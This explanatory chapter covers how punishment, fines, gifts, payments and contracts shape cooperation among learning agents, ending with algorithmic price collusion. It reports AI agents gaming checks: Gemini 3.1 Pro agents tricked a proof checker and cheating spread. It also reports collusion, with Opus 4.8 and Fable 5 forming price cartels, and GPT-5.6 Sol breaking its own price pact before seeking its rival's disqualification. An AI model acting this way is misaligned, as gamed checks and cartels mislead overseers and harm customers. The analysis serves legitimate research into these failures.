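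Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 declined misconduct mainly from fear of the consequences, but the evidence is the model's own reasoning, which may not show what caused its choices. If the conclusion is right, the model may misbehave where it expects no penalty. In a separate set of Andon Labs business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs and Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12. A direct test of the conclusion would be to tell the same model that an inspector catches 0%, 25% or 100% of cartels, keep everything else the same, and see whether it forms fewer cartels as the stated rate rises.

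## Punishment by other agents

Peer punishment is a loss that one agent imposes on another because of something the other did. The punisher usually gives up some of its own reward to do this, whereas a designer's penalty lowers only the penalized agent's reward. Peer punishment also requires another agent to notice the offence and respond to it. The punisher can be a bystander, but retaliation comes from the agent that was harmed. An agent may also retaliate against a punishment it deserved.

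Punishment and sabotage can be the same act. In an earlier example, a harvester gave up half a crate to jam its neighbour's conveyor, which lost the neighbour two crates. The harvester is punishing if it jams the conveyor only after its neighbour has blocked its path, whereas a harvester that jams to finish ahead does so however its neighbour behaves. Both choose the act because it lowers the neighbour's result, so punishment also fits the working definition of sabotage. Only the trigger differs, so one day's record of jamming isn't enough to tell them apart.

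### Threats in repeated play

Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. It can keep two harvesters cooperating if δ, the chance that they meet again, is at least one third, because a defector gains 1 crate today but loses 2 on every later day. The threat is credible because the punishment is mutual defection, and defecting is each harvester's best choice when the other defects.

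Grim trigger does badly when machines make mistakes, since a single accidental block ends cooperation permanently. A shorter punishment deters almost as well and does much less harm after an accident.

| Days of mutual defection after an offence | Smallest δ that deters | Crates each machine loses after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 6 |
| No end | 0.33 | 2 every day |

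After one agent commits an offence, both agents would do better to forgive it than to carry out the punishment. If they can talk, they may agree to skip the punishment, and an agent that expects this has less reason to avoid the offence.

Threats can also support bad arrangements. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any division of payoffs they can produce together can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the harvester game, a neighbour that always defects can hold a machine down to 1 crate a day.

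Suppose machine A blocks machine B every second day, B never resists, and both cooperate on the days between. A averages 3.5 crates a day and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, B does best to submit once δ is about 0.77 or more. Once δ reaches 0.5, the same threat could also make both machines throw away half a crate every day for no reason. Finding that agents follow a rule and punish those who break it therefore doesn't show that the rule is good.

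### Who pays for the punishment

In a large group, punishing an offender through mutual defection also hurts everyone who kept to the rules. Jamming the offender's conveyor is more precise, but the machine that does it loses half a crate. Suppose ten machines share an orchard, one keeps blocking the rest, and a single jam would make it stop. If each of the other nine gains 0.3 crates as a result, they gain 2.7 crates in total. But the machine that does the jamming ends up 0.2 crates worse off than if nobody had acted, and 0.5 worse off than if another machine had done it.

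Punishment removes the gain from defecting, but it benefits the whole group while reducing the punisher's own reward, so each agent prefers to leave it to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Agents could also punish those who fail to punish, but that reduces their reward too, so another level of punishment would be needed to enforce it, and so on without end.

Agents can escape the regress by paying into a common fund that hires an enforcer. Punishers can also benefit directly, either by earning a reputation that brings them better partners or by keeping part of what the offender loses. An agent's own reward rule can even make it willing to punish at a loss to itself. In Hughes and colleagues' orchard, for example, a single envious agent restrained the others by fining them for overpicking.

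### People who punish at their own expense

People often punish even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put participants in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens per round. Every token put into a joint project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each member ended up with 32 tokens. If one member contributed nothing while the others still contributed everything, the free-rider ended up with 44 and the other three with 24 each.

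In one version, participants saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and three points cost 4. A lone free-rider who received three points would drop from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. Two points would leave the free-rider with 35.2 tokens, still more than contributing would earn.

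A selfish participant wouldn't buy any punishment points, at least in the sessions that mixed the groups again after every round, because the chance of being matched with the same three people in the next round was below 0.05% and nobody could recognise them. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the tenth and final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the tokens, depending on the condition, and in groups that stayed together, 82.5% of participants contributed everything in the last round, even though no later rounds remained.

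Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. Free-riding provoked strong negative emotions among contributors, and people punished a free-rider more heavily the further that person fell below the group's standard. They later called this behaviour altruistic punishment, and argued in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2003) that research on the evolution of cooperation should focus strongly on explaining it.

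Punishment can raise contributions without making the group richer. If three members each give a lone free-rider one punishment point, the free-rider loses 13.2 tokens and the punishers lose 3, for a total of 16.2. If the free-rider then contributes fully, the group gains 12 tokens per round, so it needs two rounds to recover the loss.

People also punish cooperators. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on a similar game run in 16 cities. In some cities, participants often punished members who had contributed more than the punisher had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. The motive may be revenge for earlier punishment or resentment of people who make others look bad. Where antisocial punishment was common, the option to punish increased cooperation much less.

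### Agents that learn when to punish

Punishing another agent lowers the punisher's own reward, and a trained agent has no anger to make it punish anyway, unless its reward rule supplies a substitute. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested whether reputation could take the place of anger. Groups of five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Depending on the version, an agent could respond after each round by punishing its own partner (direct punishment), an agent in a game it had no part in (third-party punishment), or both.

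An agent lost 10 points when it punished another agent, and the target lost 3. If the target had just defected, the punisher received 7 points in one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. Punishing a defector also raised the punisher's public reputation, and in half the versions agents could choose their partners by reputation.

When punishing brought a net loss, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection. When it brought a net gain, all learned to cooperate. The prospect of better partners did not offset even a 3-point loss, although agents that could choose their partners learned to pick cooperators nearly every time.

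The versions that led to cooperation differed in a way that a designer could easily miss:

| Punishment allowed | Cooperation at the end | Group's total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

The difference comes from punishment of cooperators. Punishing a defector lowers the two agents' combined score by 1 point, since the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. Punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Agents limited to direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, and defection remained common for about 350 episodes. Because defection stayed common, the agents had plenty of practice with defectors and learned to punish only them. But as defectors became rarer, so did punishment, and about a tenth of the agents kept defecting.

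Third-party punishment produced cooperation much sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents then met too few defectors to learn when punishing is worthwhile, and the agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Allowing both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities for this mistake. The most wasteful arrangement would have looked the best if cooperation were the only measure.

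More information about other agents could reduce cooperation. Defection became dominant when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish. Punishment seems to have worked better when based on an agent's most recent action than on its general record.

In the scheme that worked, the agents only carry out the punishment, while the designer decides what counts as an offence and supplies the reward for punishing it. The environment detects defectors and gives the punisher 12 points, although the defector loses only 3.

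### Practice on pointless rules

Extra rules, even useless ones, might help agents that punish badly because they see too few offences. Raphael Köster and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 12 agents that collected berries and could punish one another. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, agents punished the innocent less often when the environment also had "silly rules", which benefited nobody. This is probably because more rules create more violations, so agents get more practice at telling offenders from innocent agents.

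However, the berries were plentiful and no agent gained by taking what the group needed, so the experiment didn't test a social dilemma. In practice, a pointless rule also makes agents give up harmless options and gets some of them punished for nothing. The folk theorem is another reason for caution, because agents trained to enforce any existing rule will also enforce a harmful one.

### Fines as income

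Letting the punisher keep the fine solves the second-order problem without a subsidy. In Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien's *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021), each agent chose whether to cooperate and, at the same time, could name an act to fine. If its randomly assigned partner committed that act, the fine moved from the partner's reward to the punisher's. This kept the total reward the same and let agents punish without reducing their own reward.

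With fines, cooperation rose above 90% in groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents, whereas without them it stayed low and unstable. But agents could fine cooperation as well as defection. In one set of runs with 64 agents, roughly 50 cooperated and fined defection, 10 cooperated and fined cooperation, and 4 defected and fined cooperation.

Once about 60 of the 64 agents cooperated, an agent could collect more by fining cooperation than by fining defection, because it would collect from nearly every partner instead of about one in sixteen. Most agents had learned to fine defection early on, when defectors were common, and kept doing it. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in their analysis of the two-player game, and they suggest that learning settled on cooperation because the agents experimented less over time. Agents that kept experimenting might discover that fining cooperation is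 more profitable, and cooperating would then no longer protect an agent from fines.

Dasgupta and Musolesi avoid this problem by rewarding agents only for punishing defectors, but someone must then decide who the defectors are. If the designer lets the punishers decide and keep what they gain from punishing, they have a reason to label every agent a defector.

### Punishment by formula

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, consider it unrealistic to assume that agents gain from punishing others. In their method, punishers always lose reward, and in the main experiments they lose as much as the fine they impose. The method is instead meant to keep agents from wasting punishment.

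Each agent first trains a detector, a network that estimates which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce the first agent's reward. If the other agent has five possible actions and the detector gives the chosen one a probability above one fifth, that action counts as a defection. The higher the probability, the heavier the punishment. The agent also tracks whether its punishments reduce defection. If they don't, it becomes less likely to punish again, so it stops giving up reward to punish an opponent that doesn't respond.

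The method did well in four small grid games. In one, the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. Agents using the method learned to leave each other's coins alone and reached a joint reward of 24.6. With an untrained detector, they earned almost nothing. Fixing the chance of punishment at 100% made no real difference here, because the agents soon did little that warranted punishment. Adjusting the chance mattered against opponents programmed always to defect, because an agent that couldn't adjust it kept punishing them and lowered its own reward.

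Tang and colleagues also calculate how large a fine must be to make contributing the better choice in a public goods game with five agents. Each has 1 point to contribute, and the game triples all contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 points from its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor, contributing becomes the better choice once each fine is above 0.1 points. In the experiments, a fine of 0.3 points produced full cooperation even when the agent imposing it lost 1.4 points, over four times as much as the target lost.

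Punishment works here even though it greatly reduces the punisher's own reward, because the formula determines when agents punish and they learn only how to act in the rest of the game. An agent loses the same amount by punishing whether or not it contributes, so the loss doesn't affect its choice to contribute. The experiments show that agents committed to punishing can bring about cooperation. They don't solve the second-order problem of why a self-interested agent would accept such a commitment, because the designer imposed it.

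The detector also treats anything that hurts the watching agent as defection. That would include blocking in the orchard, but also a rival's lower price in a market, so sellers using the method could punish one another for competing.

For comparison, the researchers ran two methods that reward agents for punishing. The one by Schmid and colleagues did worse in three of the four games than ordinary learners that could punish but got no reward for it, because its agents neglected the game itself. The other method rewards agents for enforcing the group's consensus, and under it both players of the Coin Game ended up punishing everything and collected no coins. The researchers were testing competitors to their own method, but one would expect these failures when agents are rewarded for punishing.

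### Language models that prefer rewards

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group, chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project, and received an equal share of 1.6 times the group's total contributions. Members of the group with punishment could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 away. The instructions described the rules but did not set a goal.

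The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment. A free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
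| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The title refers to the reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini reasoned that nothing enforced cooperation, so its best strategy was to contribute nothing, which is correct under the standard theory of the game. Llama argued instead that a large contribution would increase the project's earnings and might influence how others rewarded it.

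The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, developer and training. The pattern also isn't uniform, since o3-mini at medium reasoning never free-rode and always chose the group with sanctions, although it stuck rigidly to contributing around half its tokens. At high reasoning, it completed only one run. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models that also reason at length can be generous. In Perrault and Wilder's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to benefit a model described as its continuation.

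The models' preference for rewards is clearer. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence, but rewarding had an advantage under these rules because a reward token only moves from one member to another, while using a punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

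Llama agents contributed more than GPT-4o agents, but their punishments, though rare, were enough to cancel out the gain. With Llama's average contribution and no punishment, each agent would have earned about 51 tokens per round. The actual average was 46.8, a loss that corresponds to roughly one punishment token per agent per round. GPT-4o agents, which almost never punished, earned 48.1.

A reward has to be paid each time somebody cooperates, while a threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone obeys. This weakness of rewards doesn't show in this game because the agents received new tokens for sanctions in every round. If they had to pay for rewards out of their earnings from the project, each would again prefer to let the others pay.

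### Cheating among mathematics agents

Agents may also try to enforce a rule when they have no means to do so. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read every accepted proof in a shared library.

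After about an hour, when the group had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to trick the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. DeepMind classed 9% of the agents as exploiters and another 5% as converts, which hesitated before they joined in. Another 62% never noticed, and the remaining 24% refused to cheat and objected.

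The objectors warned others, reported the fault, proposed repairs and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheaters. One announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Such a boycott fails to punish the cheaters, because the boycotter gives up its own chance of credit while they lose nothing and may even gain from having one fewer competitor.

The designer's penalty had already failed. Agents that saw false proofs enter the library concluded that the warning was a bluff. Problems also left the list once they counted as solved, so a rival's false proof could waste an honest agent's work, and some of the agents that switched to cheating did so for that reason. Nobody was reading complaints as they came in, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it or sanction its submitter.

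DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents tools to punish one another, with graduated sanctions. The objectors outnumbered the cheaters, which is encouraging, but the cheaters would have had the same tools. In the vending-machine games, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut a price it had itself proposed, then asked management to fine or disqualify Claude Opus 5 for matching the cut. A system that acted on every accusation would have let the agent that broke the pact remove its rival. In the mathematics experiment, checking the disputed proof could have settled who was right, so a sanction could have depended on the result rather than on how many agents complained.

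## Payments and contracts between agents

A transfer is reward that one agent gives to another, freely or under an agreement. The agents stay selfish, but transfers change which action earns each of them the most. A designer can instead build in concern for others by adding part of a neighbour's reward to an agent's own, in which case nobody gives anything up. Agents can arrange transfers themselves, in money, credits or computing time, without anyone rewriting their reward rules.

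Two arrangements would end the dilemma in the harvester game. Each machine could give the other a quarter of its crates, or a machine that defects against a cooperator could give the cooperator 1 crate in compensation. Both arrangements produce the same payoff table.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

A machine no longer gains anything by defecting, and a slightly larger share or payment makes cooperating strictly better. The compensation removes greed as a reason to defect, because the defector loses its extra crate. It also removes fear, because a victim now gets as much as it would by defecting too.

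When both machines cooperate, each gives the other 0.75 crates a day under sharing and nothing under compensation. Sharing also discourages work. With the power costs from the earlier shared-harvest example, a machine that keeps three quarters of its crates picks 7.5 instead of 10. The drawback of compensation is that somebody has to establish who defected, whereas enforcing sharing only requires counting crates.

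### The smallest share that works

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much of its own reward each agent can keep if cooperation is to be its best choice whatever the others do. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the harvester game, and the answer is three quarters. In general, if an act gains an agent g and loses its neighbour L, an agent that keeps a share s gains s × g from the act but loses (1 − s) × L of what it would have received. The act stops paying once

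s ≤ L/(g + L)

With more than two machines, the answer depends on which machines affect which others. Suppose a machine still loses 1 crate by cooperating, and the others gain 3 in total.

| Number of machines | Share each can keep if the benefit is spread over all the others | Share each can keep if the benefit goes to one neighbour in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
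| 100 | 3% | 75% |

When the benefit is spread over 99 machines, each receives very little from any one cooperator and has little to give back. In the ring, each machine hands a quarter of its crates to the one machine whose cooperation benefits it. If the machines in the ring divided their payments equally among everyone, they could keep no more than in the middle column. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which a machine's influence halves with each step of distance. In that circle, each machine can keep about 43%, regardless of how many machines there are, and needs to pay only its two nearest neighbours.

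These agreements have to be binding, and all the agents have to value the currency equally. Courts could enforce the agreements, or computer code could make the payments automatically. Even so, a rational agent may decline to sign. In Chicken, for example, an agent that expects the other to give way can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement.

### Gifts without an agreement

A simpler approach is to let agents give reward away at any time. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Perolat and colleagues' harvest game with ten agents and gave each agent a second beam, which split a reward of 1 among the agents it reached. In one version, the giver lost what it gave. In the other two, it gave from a separate budget that it couldn't keep, either 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples collected. Agents couldn't tell one another apart, so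 they couldn't favour partners that had been generous before.

Agents without gifts and agents with either kind of budget overpicked and went through a long collapse between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Agents that paid for their own gifts had only a small dip and reached their final harvest level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Generosity explains little of this. Agents sometimes acted at random during training and gave reward away by accident. They could avoid these losses by knocking out whoever stood in front of them, and Lupu and Precup believe this taught them early to aim the knockout beam. When apples became scarce, they were already good at removing rivals. The gifts may also have encouraged some restraint, since these agents became greedy more slowly when tested with both beams disabled. But they eventually became greedy, and gifting almost stopped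 in every group.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that gifts deducted from the giver's reward add no new pure-strategy equilibria to a game played once. The agents choose their gifts and actions at the same time, so a gift can't influence what the recipient does in that round. It only lowers the giver's reward, so nobody gives at equilibrium. Gifts therefore can't fix the harvester game if the machines play it once.

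When a game has several equilibria, gifts might still affect which one learners reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt where hunting together is worth 2 to each agent and foraging is worth 1. The table shows how often agents learned to hunt together across 1,024 runs.

| Loss from hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
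| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. But in a single round, an agent receives a gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change which choice has the higher average reward. Gifts must help by changing how the agents learn. Even with gifts, about four in five runs ended in foraging.

### Learning what to pay for

An agent that judges a payment by its immediate effect counts it only as a loss. Suppose harvester A pays harvester B 1.2 crates each day that B cooperates. The payment arrives after B has acted, so its immediate effect is that A loses 1.2 crates. But B gives up only 1 crate by cooperating, so B learns to cooperate more often, and A receives 3 crates for each additional 1.2 it pays.

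Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed agents that take this later effect into account. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which uses the agent's observations and the other agents' actions to set a reward for each of the others. The others update their policies using all the rewards they receive. The giver then works out how the rewards it gave changed those policies and how the new policies affect its own reward from the game, and uses this to adjust its incentive function. In the experiments, agents often found a nearly optimal division of labour.

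The method requires the paying agent to see every other agent's actions and predict how each will learn from a payment, which is much easier in a simulator than between rival companies. Paying others also gives an agent no reason to cooperate itself, so another agent has to pay it as well.

### Payments that follow the scale of rewards

A payment of 1 crate stops working if all the payoffs become ten times larger, because defecting then gains 10. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that calculates payments from the agents' rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. With two agents, the neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

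Suppose a harvester has been exploiting its neighbour for a long time. It reports 4 crates, and the neighbour, whose average is 0, replies with −4. The harvester ends with 0 and the neighbour with 4, so cooperating is now 3 crates better than defecting, whatever the other machine does. Multiplying every payoff by ten would also multiply the payment by ten.

The swap is complete only if the victim's average has already fallen to zero. If this were the first offence and the victim had averaged 3 crates until today, it would reply with −1 and the defector would keep 3, the same as it would have got by cooperating. The deterrent grows only as the exploitation continues.

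When only one of the two agents reports, it always ends up with its neighbour's average, so it also loses the reward for harmless skill. For example, a machine that picks 5 crates from its own rows while its neighbour averages 3 is left with 3.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE while rewards grew, shrank, rose in steps or swung up and down during training. DRIVE agents kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and a harvest game with 12 agents, apart from brief dips when the swings brought rewards close to zero. Agents trained with fixed payments stopped much of their cooperation in nearly every case. Yang and colleagues' method continued to work in the four-player Coin Game but deteriorated elsewhere.

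The paper also uses a calculation to show why the two-player Coin Game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. Suppose the agents take one coin per step and each colour is equally likely.

- If both take only their own colour, each averages 0.5.
- If both take every coin they can, each averages 0, because a gain of 1 on half the steps is cancelled by a loss of 2 on a quarter of them.
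- If only one steals, it gets all the coins of its own colour and half of its partner's, for an average of 0.75. The victim takes a coin on a quarter of the steps and loses 2 on another quarter, for an average of −0.25.

Altmann and colleagues give 1.5 and −0.5 for the last case, which is twice as much. Those figures can't be right for one coin per step, because they add up to 1, which is what two cooperators earn together, and every theft reduces the total reward. The corrected payoffs still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the paper's conclusion holds. Under Willis and colleagues' approach, handing over a third of all rewards would be enough to remove the gain from stealing.

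DRIVE also depends on honest reports. A lone defector that reports nothing keeps its 4 crates, and a dishonest neighbour can take reward from a cooperator. If a cooperating harvester reports 3 crates and its neighbour, which also has 3, falsely claims an average of 0, the neighbour ends up with 6 and the cooperator with none. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

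### Contracts that agents propose and accept

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract specifying who pays whom in each situation. If all the others accept, the environment makes the payments automatically, and if anyone refuses, they play the original game.

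The paper proves that if agents can see the full state of the game and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best choice from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.

In the harvester game, each machine gets 1 crate without a contract. Machine A proposes that a lone defector pay its victim 4 crates, and that B pay A 1.9 crates whenever both cooperate. Cooperating is then best for both, and A gets 4.9 crates while B gets 1.1. B accepts because refusing would leave it with 1. A benefits from making the total as large as possible because it keeps everything beyond the small share B needs to accept the contract.

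The theorem therefore guarantees a large harvest but not a fair division. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality, if B's envy weight were above about 0.03, B would refuse this contract and A would have to offer more.

In experiments, agents with contracts learned to cooperate in simple dilemmas and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared harvest. In the pollution game, for example, the contract paid agents for removing waste. The expanded version of this work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024), shows that a wider choice of contracts can raise the agents' total reward even when they see only part of the game. A wider choice is harder to explore, so the researchers added a training method that prepares agents to play under many different contracts.

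There is less evidence about language-model agents. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum (2024) let agents in the video game Minecraft write contracts in ordinary language, which a judge then applied. Preliminary experiments suggested that contracts improved the results. The judge matters because agents often break agreements that nobody enforces, as the sellers in the Vending-Bench Arena did. But a language-model judge can misread a contract, a risk that the automatic payments in the earlier experiments avoided.

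### Promises that need no consent

Whether payments guarantee an efficient outcome depends on how agents arrange them. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied players who can each make binding promises of payment before a game, without the other's consent. They showed that the outcome can be inefficient even if promises cost nothing to make and everyone knows all the payoffs.

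Such promises can work in the harvester game. When each machine promises to give the other 2 crates if it alone defects, both cooperate, and neither can get more than 3 crates by changing its promise.

Suppose a lone defector gets 5 crates instead of 4. Two cooperators still produce the most, 6 crates in total, so at least one of them ends up with 3 or fewer. That machine can do better by promising to return anything its neighbour pays it, offering the neighbour 1.1 crates to cooperate, and then defecting. The neighbour cooperates because 1.1 crates is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. The defector keeps 3.9 crates, which is more than the 3 or fewer it had before. So no set of promises that leads both machines to cooperate is stable.

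This manoeuvre benefits the machine that uses it in any Prisoner's Dilemma where greed is larger than fear. It works because the neighbour can't stop the other machine from changing its promises. Under a contract, neither machine's payments take effect until both have agreed to the whole arrangement. The outcome still depends on who may propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which two agents can both make proposals and the result is inefficient.

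### Extortion, staged good behaviour and missing clauses

An agent can demand more under a contract if it can make refusal worse for the other agent. In the example above, B accepted 1.1 crates because refusing would have left it with 1. If A threatens to jam B's conveyor after a refusal, and B believes the threat, B expects refusing to leave it with −1. A could then demand almost 4 crates instead of almost 2, which would put B in debt because it has only 3. A would lose half a crate by jamming, so a selfish machine that plays only once wouldn't carry out the threat. But an agent that meets many partners might carry it out so that later partners believe its threats. Allowing payments can therefore give an agent a reason to prepare sabotage it would otherwise have no use for.

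Payments for good behaviour can also reward an agent for behaving badly first. An agent that learns what to pay for has no reason to pay a neighbour that would cooperate anyway, so a neighbour that learns this can earn more by appearing reluctant. If a contract pays for each piece of waste removed from a river, an agent may let the waste build up before cleaning it. Paying for a clean river instead would remove this incentive, but it would be harder to tell which agents had done the work.

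A contract may also fail to cover the harm that occurs. For example, one pair of harvesters might agree on compensation of 2 crates for blocking, while another pair agrees that each machine will hand over 30% of its crates.

| Act | Actor gains | Neighbour loses | Stopped by compensation for blocking? | Stopped by a 30% share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Loosening the neighbour's belt | 0.8 | 4 | No | Yes |
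| Stealing crates | 1.5 | 2 | No | No |

The share deters belt-loosening because the saboteur loses 30% of the 4 crates its neighbour would have picked, and it does so even though nobody named belt-loosening. It doesn't deter theft, because the gain from theft is larger relative to the harm. To stop theft, each machine would have to hand over at least 43% of its crates, which would further weaken its reason to pick them.

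## Cooperation that harms people outside the group

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or defeats the designer's aim. In Vending-Bench, for example, sellers made price pacts and gained at their customers' expense. Similarly, a contract that covers every harm two harvesters might do to each other can still leave out the people who buy their fruit. A designer who rewards cooperation without specifying who should benefit from it also rewards collusion.

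### A customer in the harvester game

Suppose both harvesters sell to the same village. A machine now cooperates by holding back fruit to keep the price up, and defects by selling all it can. The machines' payoffs are the same as before, but the villagers lose the equivalent of 3 crates for each machine that cooperates.

| | Both machines | Villagers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 | 6 |
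| One defects | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Both defect | 2 | 6 | 8 |

When the machines cooperate, they gain 4 crates in total and the villagers lose 6. Mutual defection, which used to be the outcome to avoid, is now the best outcome for everyone combined.

The mechanisms that secured cooperation in earlier versions of the game depend only on the agents' own payoffs, so they all still work when the cooperation harms people outside the group.

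| Device | Level at which the machines cooperate | Villagers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play with permanent retaliation | Chance of meeting again of at least 1/3 | 6 |
| Shared reward | Any chance of meeting again | 6 |
| Concern weight | Above 1/3 | 6 |
| Fine for defecting | Expected fine above 1 | 6 |
| Tax on harm to the other machine | 3 | 6 |
| Compensation for a lone defector's victim | Above 1 | 6 |

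Peer punishment can also sustain cooperation that harms outsiders. For example, a machine that jams its neighbour's conveyor after the neighbour cuts its price is protecting the cartel. Under the folk theorem, threats can sustain arrangements that are bad for the players, and this applies equally to arrangements that are bad for outsiders.

Under a comparative reward, by contrast, each machine is scored on its own crates minus its neighbour's. The pair gains nothing from a cartel, because their scores add up to zero whatever they do. This protects the villagers from collusion, but it also gives the machines a reason to jam each other's conveyors, and the villagers lose fruit when that happens.

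A designer can also include the villagers' crates in each machine's reward. Suppose the reward includes w times the neighbour's crates and u times the villagers'. Colluding then changes a machine's reward by −1 + 3w − 3u, so it pays only if w exceeds u by more than 1/3, meaning that the reward favours the neighbour well above the villagers. If the two weights are equal, colluding lowers the reward by 1, however large or small the weights are.

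### Algorithms that learned to keep prices up

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later put language models into the same market. In their version, if two firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

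units, each of which costs it 1 to supply. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. From this formula we can calculate what is at stake. The buyers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay.

| | Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Nash equilibrium) | 1.47 each | 22.3 each | 71.5 |
| Highest joint profit | 1.92 each | 33.7 each | 32.7 |
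| One seller undercuts the joint price | 1.66 and 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 | 45.7 |

As in the harvester game, a seller earns the most by undercutting a cooperator and the least by being undercut. If both sellers move from competition to the joint price, they together gain 22.9 and the buyers lose 38.8. A threat to compete forever after any price cut is enough to sustain the joint price if the chance of another round is about 0.39 or more.

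Calvano's programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts by lowering their own prices, which they then gradually raised again over several periods. Nobody had programmed them to do either. But the programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether companies would use them.

### Language models with a profit goal

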